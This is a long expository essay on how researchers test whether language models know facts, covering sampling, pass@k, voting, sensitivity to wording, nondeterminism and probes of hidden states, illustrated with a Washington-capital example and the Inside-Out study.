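The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through mailing lists, and the short statements left out some detail. The one for true belief didn't mention consistency, so we can't infer much from the ratings about Sartwell's stricter version. Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More people in both groups said that models could have knowledge in theory. Fierro and colleagues think the disagreement arises partly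 because the two groups define knowledge differently, in which case better models alone would not end it.

### Four kinds of test

Researchers measuring what a model knows rarely begin with a philosophical account of knowledge. They choose a test, which implies a standard for what counts as knowing. Most of these tests are of four kinds.

The simplest standard requires one correct answer. In an influential 2019 test, Fabio Petroni and colleagues had models complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is ___" and counted a fact as known if the model filled the blank correctly. This measures true belief in the lightweight sense, as a teacher does when counting the students who answer "Vienna" for the capital of Austria. The test is easy to run on thousands of facts, but it can't distinguish a stored fact from a lucky guess. It can also miss a fact that the model would have produced with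 different wording.

Other researchers require correct answers across several wordings. Fierro and colleagues note that a model may complete the sentence above with "Berlin" and then complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with "Hamburg". Some tests also ask about related facts. A model that states that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also be able to say that he lives in Miami. Testing wordings and consequences comes closer to the strict version of true belief. Such testing matches the predictive account if researchers check only the consequences that matter for some purpose.

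A ranking test compares the model's confidence in the right answer with its confidence in wrong ones, whether or not the model outputs the right answer. One possible score is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. Fierro and colleagues define a model's belief as high confidence relative to the alternatives, so the test measures the belief condition. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, belief in the traditional analysis is something close to being sure, and Baumann (2019) argues in *Knowledge Requires Belief* that the conviction needed for knowledge can differ from the conviction needed for belief as such. A right answer that ranks first with a probability of 0.30 might pass a ranking test without meeting either standard.

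Finally, researchers can read a model's internal states, usually by training a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This method fits the knowledge bank account best of the five. It could also serve the virtue account if the probe could distinguish recall from guessing. But as with Othello-GPT, a probe alone can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

The survey's respondents most often accepted accounts of knowledge based on justified belief or intellectual virtue. None of these four tests by itself checks whether a model has a good justification for its answer or reached it by aiming at the truth, so a model can pass all four and still lack what many philosophers mean by knowledge.

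The Washington example shows how the tests can disagree about a single fact. Suppose the 0.10 left over for other answers includes 0.04 for Spokane and 0.03 for Tacoma, two other cities in the state. Suppose also that researchers ask for the capital in ten wordings. They also train a probe on other questions and use it to score the candidate answers. All the results below are invented.

| Test | Result | Does the model know? |
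|---|---|---|
| One answer, greedy decoding | Seattle | No |
| Ten wordings, greedy decoding | Olympia seven times, Seattle three times | Yes if a majority is enough, no if all ten must be right |
| Ranking by probability | Olympia above Spokane and Tacoma, below Seattle | No if the right answer must beat every wrong one |
| Probe | 0.8 for Olympia, 0.4 for Seattle | Yes, if the probe is reliable |

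All four results could be accurate. The original wording might favour Seattle because careless writers often use similar words, while most of the other wordings produce Olympia. The probe might detect a record of the capital that affects the output too little to make Olympia more likely than Seattle. Even the simplest test could give different results on different runs, because with sampling at temperature 1 the model would pass it 35% of the time. Asking whether the model "really" knew adds nothing to these results unless the person asking says which standard they mean.

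### Could anything show that the model did not know?

If a model can know an answer and still get it wrong, a defender of the model can explain away any mistake. The defender can call a wrong answer a slip and treat a right answer on the twentieth try as proof that the model knew it all along. No result would then count against the claim that the model knows the answer, which would make the claim empty.

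This is a serious problem for claims made after the fact. Suppose a model has stored nothing about Washington's capital and picks at random from ten cities in the state, including Olympia. Over 20 tries, it has an 88% chance of naming Olympia at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). Anyone who keeps asking until the right answer appears will nearly always get it, even though the model doesn't know it. Rewording the question carries a similar risk. "Isn't it Olympia?" supplies the answer, and a hint about the site of the ancient Olympic Games lets the model work it out from the question.

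Austin's golfer shows how to avoid the problem, as long as someone says beforehand what counts as being able to make the putt. Suppose that golfers who have mastered it succeed 95% of the time, that those who haven't succeed 40% of the time, and that both possibilities are equally likely at the start. One miss is evidence against the ability, because it makes it 12 times as likely that the golfer hasn't mastered the putt as that they have (0.60/0.05). If the golfer then holes nine of the next ten, mastery becomes about 17 times as likely as the alternative. If the golfer had holed only five, mastery would have been extremely unlikely. But if the golfer's defenders can lower the 95% after each miss, no number of misses can refute them.

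Brown and McNeill's experiment had a similar safeguard. Students guessed the first letter before they heard the word, so they couldn't adjust their guesses to fit it. For a language model, researchers can choose the wordings, the number of attempts, the help allowed and the required share of right answers before they see any results. They can also check that the procedure doesn't credit the model with facts it could not have learned, such as the capitals of invented countries. They need to test any probe on questions that weren't used to train it. Under these rules, results can count against the claim that a model knows a fact, and for many facts they will.

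The rules leave researchers some choices. One group might require correct answers to a majority of the ten wordings and another to all ten, and they would then disagree about whether the model knows the fact about Olympia, even though they agreed on everything it did. It therefore helps to call a fact encoded if a model has stored it in its parameters according to a stated test. A wrong answer about an encoded fact is then a recall failure, and readers who doubt this can check the test.

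## What changes when the same question is asked again?

When a user asks for the capital of Washington again in a new conversation, using the same words, the model samples again from the same probabilities. Rewording the question or adding to it also changes the probabilities. A right answer to the repeated question therefore shows that the model already gave that answer some probability the first time, while a right answer to a changed question may be due to the change.

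### Many draws from one distribution

Suppose that each draw is correct with probability *p*. The chance that *k* draws in a row are all wrong is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one is right, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Olympia's probability is 0.35, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 73% in three draws, 88% in five and 99% in ten. But the earlier guesser, who picks at random from ten cities, also names it at least once in ten draws 65% of the time. Seeing Olympia at least once is only about 1.5 times as likely from the model as from the guesser, so it is weak evidence. The number of times it appears is more informative. The model names Olympia four or more times in ten draws 49% of the time, about 38 times as often as the guesser, who does so 1.3% of the time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses eight responses per question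 because a single response is a noisy test of whether a model knows a fact.

Researchers usually report pass@k as an average over all the questions in a benchmark. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives this as the mean of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly on a single try. Two models with the same average on single tries can therefore have very different pass@k. A model with a probability of 0.35 on every question has a pass@10 of about 99%, while a model that is always right on 35% of the questions and never on the rest has a pass@10 of 35%.

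Asking a model again is most useful when a program can check its answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt a set of real software issues. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. Because a program can test each attempt, even a rare success is useful. Asking again helps less with plain facts, because anyone who can check "Olympia" against a list of capitals already has the answer.

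A very large *k* also makes success less meaningful. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 draws, on the grounds that more would give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach a correct solution by luck.

When a model is asked the same everyday question repeatedly, its answers often mostly agree. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 security questions from real users to several models, ten times each. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. The standard was loose, requiring only that the ten answers support each other more than not. Two of Claude 4.7's answers about HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, contradicted each other on what HTTPS guarantees, although both scored at least 9 for quality.

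### Voting

If no program can check the answers, the simplest way to use many draws is to take the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which made this method popular, had a model reason through each problem up to 40 times and kept the most common final answer. On arithmetic, this beat a single greedy chain of reasoning for all four models tested.

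Voting can pick the right answer even when most draws are wrong, as long as the wrong ones differ from one another. Suppose a model gets a sum right with probability 0.40 and spreads the other 0.60 evenly over twelve wrong results. A single draw is right 40% of the time, but a vote over many draws is nearly always right, because each wrong result has a probability of only 0.05. This pattern is common in arithmetic because calculations can go wrong in many ways.

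In the Washington example, most of the wrong draws agree on Seattle. In a vote over ten draws, Seattle wins 69% of the time and Olympia 19%, and the rest are ties. Over 100 draws, Seattle wins about 98% of the time. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) gives the general argument that each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability as the number of draws grows, so the vote settles on the most probable answer.

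This also explains why voting stops improving: once there are enough draws to identify the leading answer, more draws don't change the result. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) calculates that the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the top two probabilities, so halving the gap requires about four times as many draws. Brown and colleagues found that voting levelled off after several hundred draws, while the share of problems solved at least once kept rising.

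Thinking can change which answer is most likely. In the earlier example, it raised Olympia's overall probability to 0.69, so Olympia would win a vote over many such attempts.

A model can produce a correct answer when sampled often enough and still be unable to choose it. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measures these two abilities separately on programming tasks. The small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote up to 500 programs per task, and the researchers used model-written tests to choose among them. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, 57% of tasks had no correct program among the 500, so no method of choosing could have helped. Across four benchmarks, even the best possible use of the test results left accuracy 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points below the share of tasks with a correct program. Correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the tests.

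Having a language model choose among the answers can even lower accuracy. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) describes sets of five answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions. In 88% of the sets all five answers were the same, so a perfect chooser would have added only three points to accuracy. One model-based chooser corrected 5 of the 18 cases in which the first answer was wrong and a right one was available, but it also replaced 15 of the 283 first answers that were already right. A better judge helps. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), having a judge model pick among the answers beat a vote among four of them by 4.5 to 13.2 points. But if a stronger model picks Olympia from a weaker model's answers, the stronger model may be the one that knows the capital.

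### Is the right answer among the top candidates?

Sampling is a slow way to find out how a model ranks an answer. With an open model, researchers can read the ranking directly from the next-token distribution. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, using questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They checked whether the correct answer was among the *k* most probable tokens. For Llama-3-8B, the top token was correct for 17.2% of questions, and the top five included the correct answer for 57.9%. They conclude that models store far more facts than their answers show.

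Some of that increase would occur even if the model had not stored the facts. If a model knew only that the answer must be a city in Washington state and ranked ten such cities in an arbitrary order, the capital would be among its top five half the time. Questions about nationality or language would be even easier, because a few common answers cover most cases. To separate stored facts from this narrowing of the options, researchers could check how often a wrong answer of the same type, equally common in text, also reaches the top five. Tao and colleagues argue instead that the gap appears across many subjects and that their measure ranks models differently from ordinary accuracy, but both could be true of a measure that picks up narrowing.

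Their matching rule was also generous. It counted a token as correct if it shared at least three consecutive letters with the answer, so "John" would count for "Johnson". This matters more as the list of tokens gets longer. The smallest model they tested, Qwen2-1.5B, answered 1.2% of the questions about the most popular DBpedia entries correctly, yet it had a match among its top 100 tokens for 75.3% of them. The paper's figures for Llama-3-8B are also inconsistent, since its detailed results for the top five tokens are 48.3% for popular entries, 42.4% for less popular ones and 36.9% for rare ones, all below the headline 57.9%.

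The prompt also told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and more than half of Llama-3-8B's responses on DBpedia were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. The right answer might often have been the next most probable one. To test this, the researchers blocked the tokens for uninformative responses and had the model continue from the most probable token that remained. On popular entries, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. Llama-3-70B had the largest gain, from 11.2% to 23.0%. Blocking these tokens recovered some correct answers, but in most cases the next candidate was wrong too.

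So a model's first choice can be wrong even when it ranks the right answer highly, and this probably happens often. Tao and colleagues' results don't show how much of the 41-point gap comes from stored facts.

### Different words, different probabilities

Repeated draws don't raise Olympia's probability above 0.35, but rewording the question can. The same model might give Olympia a probability of 0.60 when asked which city is the seat of Washington's state government.

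Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect, but they may also reveal information about the answer. Suppose a user first lists Albany as the capital of New York and Sacramento as the capital of California. Neither is its state's largest city, and a model that picks up this pattern will be less likely to answer Seattle. This could happen even if the model never learned that Olympia is the capital, and it might then reach Olympia by elimination. Hints also reveal information, and so does pushback, which at least suggests that the first answer was wrong. Starting a new chat removes information instead. The model no longer conditions on the old conversation, which may have been about Seattle's museums or already contained the wrong answer.

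*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews early studies that found large effects from wording. In one, changing only spacing, capitalization and similar formatting moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another, Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid grading caused much of this variation. A program that checks for the letter B may mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes it out in words. Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and compared rigid grading with grading by another language model. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid grading. When a language model graded the answers, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates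 was half a percentage point. People also graded GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. For 88% of the questions, its answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates.

The 88% agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of it must come from questions that GPT-4.1-mini always gets wrong. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that the model gets only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right, so the 12% on which its results changed could be a large part of the questions it ever gets right.

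Hua and colleagues mostly varied the instructions and the answer format. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, and had people check that a sample of the rewordings kept the original meaning. They tested 13 models on facts and mathematics, using deterministic decoding so that random sampling could not change the answers. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but on up to 23% of the questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. GPT-4.1's average on SimpleQA was 38.3% with the original wordings and 37.4% across all of them. An average can stay this steady while individual results change, because questions that go from wrong to right offset those that go from right to wrong.

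The researchers counted "not attempted" as a separate result, so these changes were not all between right and wrong answers. GPT-3.5's result changed on 22% of the SimpleQA questions, but it got only 9% right with the original wording and 7% by majority across wordings. Some of its changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign of latent knowledge, and correct answers to every wording as reliable knowledge. Their choice of decoding removes one kind of luck from the first measure, but a model can still answer correctly because of a lucky wording. If it only vaguely associates Washington with both cities, small differences in wording may decide which one it names, and the more wordings researchers try, the more likely one is to produce Olympia.

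A model's answer also depends on how the question names its subject. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that 13 models often answered differently when a question used an alternative name or an abbreviation, and that even strong commercial models were not fully consistent. Answers can also change with the language of the question. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), newer models still give conflicting answers in different languages, though now on harder questions, and are more likely to do so on rare facts than on well-known ones like the capital of France. If a model gets a rare fact right in German and wrong in Korean, it is hard to claim that it never learned the fact, since translating the question adds no information about the answer.

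### Why answers vary even at temperature 0

The same question often gets different answers even at temperature 0, which means greedy decoding and should always give the same answer. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why.

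Computers round the results of their sums, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its programs add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

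The differences are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 had "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 had "New York City", both true. When Thinking Machines changed the programs so that they always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Rounding matters more when a model thinks at length, because one changed token early on can lead to a different line of reasoning. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these set-ups. For two models that don't write long reasoning, it was below 2 points.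 In one case where two runs diverged, the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. The differences in accuracy on this test disappeared with more precise arithmetic.

A model can still produce different text when given the same prompt again. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes this problem in both commercial services and offline tests. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's text changed at the 58th token when the batch held eight copies of the prompt instead of one.

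If the model answers immediately, rounding alone would almost never change its answer from Seattle to Olympia, because their probabilities, 0.55 and 0.35, are too far apart. If the model reasons before answering, rounding could decide a near tie between two unimportant words, and the reasoning that follows could lead to the other city. In both cases, the model receives no new information between the two answers.

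### Ceilings and floors

Pass@k measures a ceiling, the most that a perfect chooser could get out of *k* tries. The corresponding floor requires every try to be right, which has a probability of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> if the tries are independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 18 recent models. Its test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used those answers to calculate how often four tries at each of the four variants, 16 in all, would include at least one right answer, and how often all 16 would be right.

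| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the ability, since they solve nearly every task family at least once. They also found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants.

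The ceiling is less informative than it looks, because it requires only one success on any of the four variants, and the variants can have different answers. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries but failed only 11 times on the other three combined. Something in that variant may have been too hard for most of them.

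GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right for 92.4% of families. If its failures had been spread at random over all its tries, that figure would have been about 70%. It was higher because the failures were concentrated on a few questions that the model nearly always got wrong, and these failures look more like things it can't do than like slips. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

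In a few failures, a model came very close to knowing an answer and not giving it. In 42 of 132 cases where a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, it worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. The smallest models made most of the 132 mistakes.

These figures probably overstate how unreliable models are on ordinary questions. While building the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and more than half include an image. Mistakes in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. The test is also a poor measure of stored facts, because most of its questions include all the information needed to answer them.

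For a fact such as a state capital, passing the floor is strong evidence that the model knows it. A model guessing at random among ten cities would name the right one ten times in a row only once in ten billion attempts. Failing the floor is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A model that is right 95% of the time, like the golfer who has mastered the putt, gets all 16 tries right only 44% of the time.

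With the ceiling, failure is more informative than success. If Olympia never appeared in 1,000 samples, its probability would almost certainly be below about 0.3%. Even then, the model might have stored the fact, since researchers have found cases where a model's hidden states contained a correct answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

At a probability of 0.35, Olympia would pass nearly any test of the ceiling and fail nearly any test of the floor. The probability itself is more useful, since it is well above the 0.10 expected from guessing at random among ten options. But a model that had narrowed the choice to three cities and picked among them at random would name Olympia about as often, and we could not distinguish it from this model by repeating this one question, however many times we asked.

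## Do a model's internal states hold answers that its output does not?

Repeating a question can't settle whether a model has stored the fact, so some researchers examine its hidden states. If they can distinguish right answers from wrong ones better with these states than with the model's output probabilities, the model has information about the answer that its output doesn't show.

### Training and reading a probe

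The usual tool is a probe like those that researchers used on Othello-GPT, but trained to score whether an answer is correct. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from a model's training data to its answers, uses a typical recipe. Researchers collect questions, each with one right answer and one wrong answer, preferably a wrong answer that the model itself has given. They run the model on the question followed by each answer. At every layer they save the hidden state *h* for the last token. For each layer, they then look for a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and a constant *b*, such that the score

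*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. Here *w* · *h* is the same kind of sum of products that the model itself uses to score each possible next token. The model's own parameters don't change. The researchers keep the layer whose probe does best on a second set of questions and test that probe on a third.

To apply a probe to the question of Washington's capital, researchers run the model on the question followed by "Olympia", then on the question followed by "Seattle", and compare the probe's two scores. The probe scores answers that someone has proposed rather than searching the model for one. It reads a hidden state that the model computes after processing each proposed answer.

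*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe's score reflects how far a hidden state lies from the boundary the probe draws between right and wrong, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model is 80% sure. Researchers therefore often look only at the order of the scores. A common measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

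### Early evidence

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched a model's hidden states for a signal of truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They added "True" or "False" to each statement and looked for a direction along which the two versions got opposite scores. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) instead used labeled statements on six topics, including cities and animals, to train small neural networks to separate true from false.

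Hadas Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), studied answers that models had written themselves. They read the hidden states at the answer's tokens and reported that a model sometimes encodes the right answer while giving a wrong one. They also used a probe to pick the best of 30 sampled answers.

These results were suggestive, but a probe can sort single statements into true and false without the model knowing the facts behind them. A model might compute that "Seattle" is a doubtful answer for the capital of Washington without having stored that the capital is Olympia.

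### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to close this gap by comparing answers to the same question. They pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and define

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

*K* depends on which score is used to rank the answers. In the Washington example, the model's probabilities put Olympia above Spokane and Tacoma but below Seattle, so *K* is 2/3. With a probe that ranks Olympia above all three, *K* is 1. The full definition also averages over every wording of the question and counts each form of the right answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", as a separate right answer. A stricter measure, *K*\*, is 1 if the score ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

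Gekhman and colleagues distinguish external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, from internal scores, which can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

*Inside-Out* tested three external scores. The first is the probability of the whole answer, and the second adjusts that probability for length so that longer answers aren't at a disadvantage. The third is P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability that the model gives to "yes". *Inside-Out* used the letters A and B as the two options and took A's share of their combined probability as the score. P(True) is an important alternative to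 the probe because it also tests whether a model can recognise an answer, but it needs no access to hidden states.

### The experiment

The study used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three open models post-trained to follow instructions. The researchers put about 1,700 questions to each model, of four kinds: who someone married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these kinds because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They left out questions about national capitals because there are only about 200, so a model could get some right by luck.

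For each question, the researchers took the greedy answer and drew 1,000 samples at temperature 1. A larger model from another family judged each answer against the reference answer. People checked a sample of its verdicts and, for every kind of question, agreed with at least 90% of those that marked an answer correct. For 64% of questions, no generated answer matched the reference answer exactly, so the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

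Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, filtered so that they didn't reveal answers to the test questions. A model's right answers come mostly from questions it knows the answer to, and its wrong ones mostly from questions it doesn't, so a probe trained on these might learn only to detect familiar questions. The researchers therefore chose questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They used that answer as the right example and sampled at temperature 2 to get a wrong one for the same question.

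The probe had the highest average *K* in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, it was 40% above the best external score in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because Llama's P(True) score recovered much of what the probe did. P(True) beat the other two external scores every time, so even judged by their outputs alone, the models could recognise more answers than they were likely to give.

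For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although no sample contained it. Stricter conditions also required that no other form of the right answer appeared and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. Under these conditions the figure was 7.2%, or about one in eight of the questions on which every sample failed. For the other questions on which every sample failed, the probe didn't rank the right answer first either, and the model may not have stored it.

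The one-in-eight figure is more impressive the more wrong candidates there were. If a question had 50 different wrong candidates, random scores would put the right answer first only about 2% of the time.

### Picking an answer from the samples

If a probe can recognise right answers, it should help to choose among samples. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by using each score to select one of the 1,000 samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

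| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most common answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
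| Perfect chooser | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe's gain over greedy decoding is a modest 2.5 percentage points. It rises to nearly 11 points if the researchers add the reference answer to the samples, which requires already having the answer. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models sometimes fail to produce an answer they would reliably recognise.

When the samples included a right answer, the probe picked a right one only a little more than half the time. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a good measure of knowledge shouldn't reward. Puzzlingly, Gemma had the largest gap in *K* but gained only one point from the probe. The comparison also leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires hidden states.

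### The Volvo B58

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the scores with a question they asked Gemma: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The researchers count both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" as correct.

| Answer | Answer probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
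| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none of them, so three pairs are correctly ordered. Adjusting for length also puts "BMW Group" slightly above "Volvo", which leaves two correctly ordered pairs.

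P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.980, even though Gemma never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. It scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with the fourth, "BMW Group", which doesn't count. "Volvo" scores higher than two wrong answers, so P(True) ranks five of the eight pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

Even when *K* is perfect, the margins can be narrow. The probe scored "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065, and a small change in either score would have reduced *K* to 7/8. If the researchers had used the probe to accept or reject answers with a cut-off of 0.5, they would have rejected all six. *K* measures only the order of the scores, so it is closer to a measure of preference among given options than of certainty about one.

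The choice of candidates also matters. If the researchers had compared only "Volvo" with "BMW engines", all four scores would have ranked the pair correctly. Sampling from the model added "BMW", which was hard to rank correctly against "Volvo".

### Does the knowledge come from the probe?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might succeed because of what it learned rather than what the model stored. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. Researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. A large difference suggests that the hidden states contain the property being probed for. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) ran this kind of check on probes trained to sort the evidence available to a model into three classes. Across 13 models, accuracy was between 0.69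 and 0.91 with the real labels and about 0.33, chance level, with shuffled ones.

This rules out a probe that can fit anything, but not one that has learned what right answers tend to look like. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write out the conclusions of logical arguments. A classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the classifier's AUC was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818. The classifier did well because the models' wrong answers were often fragments.

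*Inside-Out* is less open to this objection. The candidates for each question are mostly short names of the same kind, and the probe's training questions didn't contain the facts it was tested on. If the probe ranks the right author of a book first, the information about that book has to come from the model. But the probe might still give higher scores to names that look plausible whatever the question is. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), the signal of correctness for well-known facts depends on information flowing from the question to the answer, while for obscure facts it depends more on patterns within the answer. The questions in *Inside-Out* were hard, and the reference answers all named real people and companies, whereas some of the models' wrong answers may have been invented names. A good control would be to add a real but wrong name to the candidates, such as the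 author of a different book, and count how often the probe ranks it first.

### Truth, uncertainty or association

A probe might also detect how uncertain a model is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using hidden states computed from the question alone. Probes that read a different model's hidden states did about as well in most cases, so much of the signal probably reflected how hard the question was. Models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. On only the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, probes that read a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on mathematics.

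Ranking answers to the same question largely avoids this problem. If a question about buses is hard for Gemma, it is equally hard whether the answer being scored is "Volvo" or "BMW", so the difficulty can't explain why one ranks higher. This is the main reason *K* is better evidence of knowledge than a probe's accuracy on a mixed set of statements.

It doesn't rule out a more specific confusion, between a true answer and one that is merely strongly associated with the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, who is strongly associated with Chicago. A model that uses this association can correctly complete a sentence about where he studied but incorrectly complete one about where he was born.

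Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether they depended on what the model had stored about the subject. They tested this by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name, and a large change in the model's predictions indicated dependence. For Llama-3-8B, existing methods separated correct answers from wrong answers that did not depend on stored information with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. For wrong answers that did, the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69. The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

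Seattle is this sort of wrong answer, so a probe might do badly on the capital of Washington even if it does well on average. The Volvo example shows that a probe can rank the right answer above a strongly associated wrong one, since BMW has an obvious link to B58, but we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

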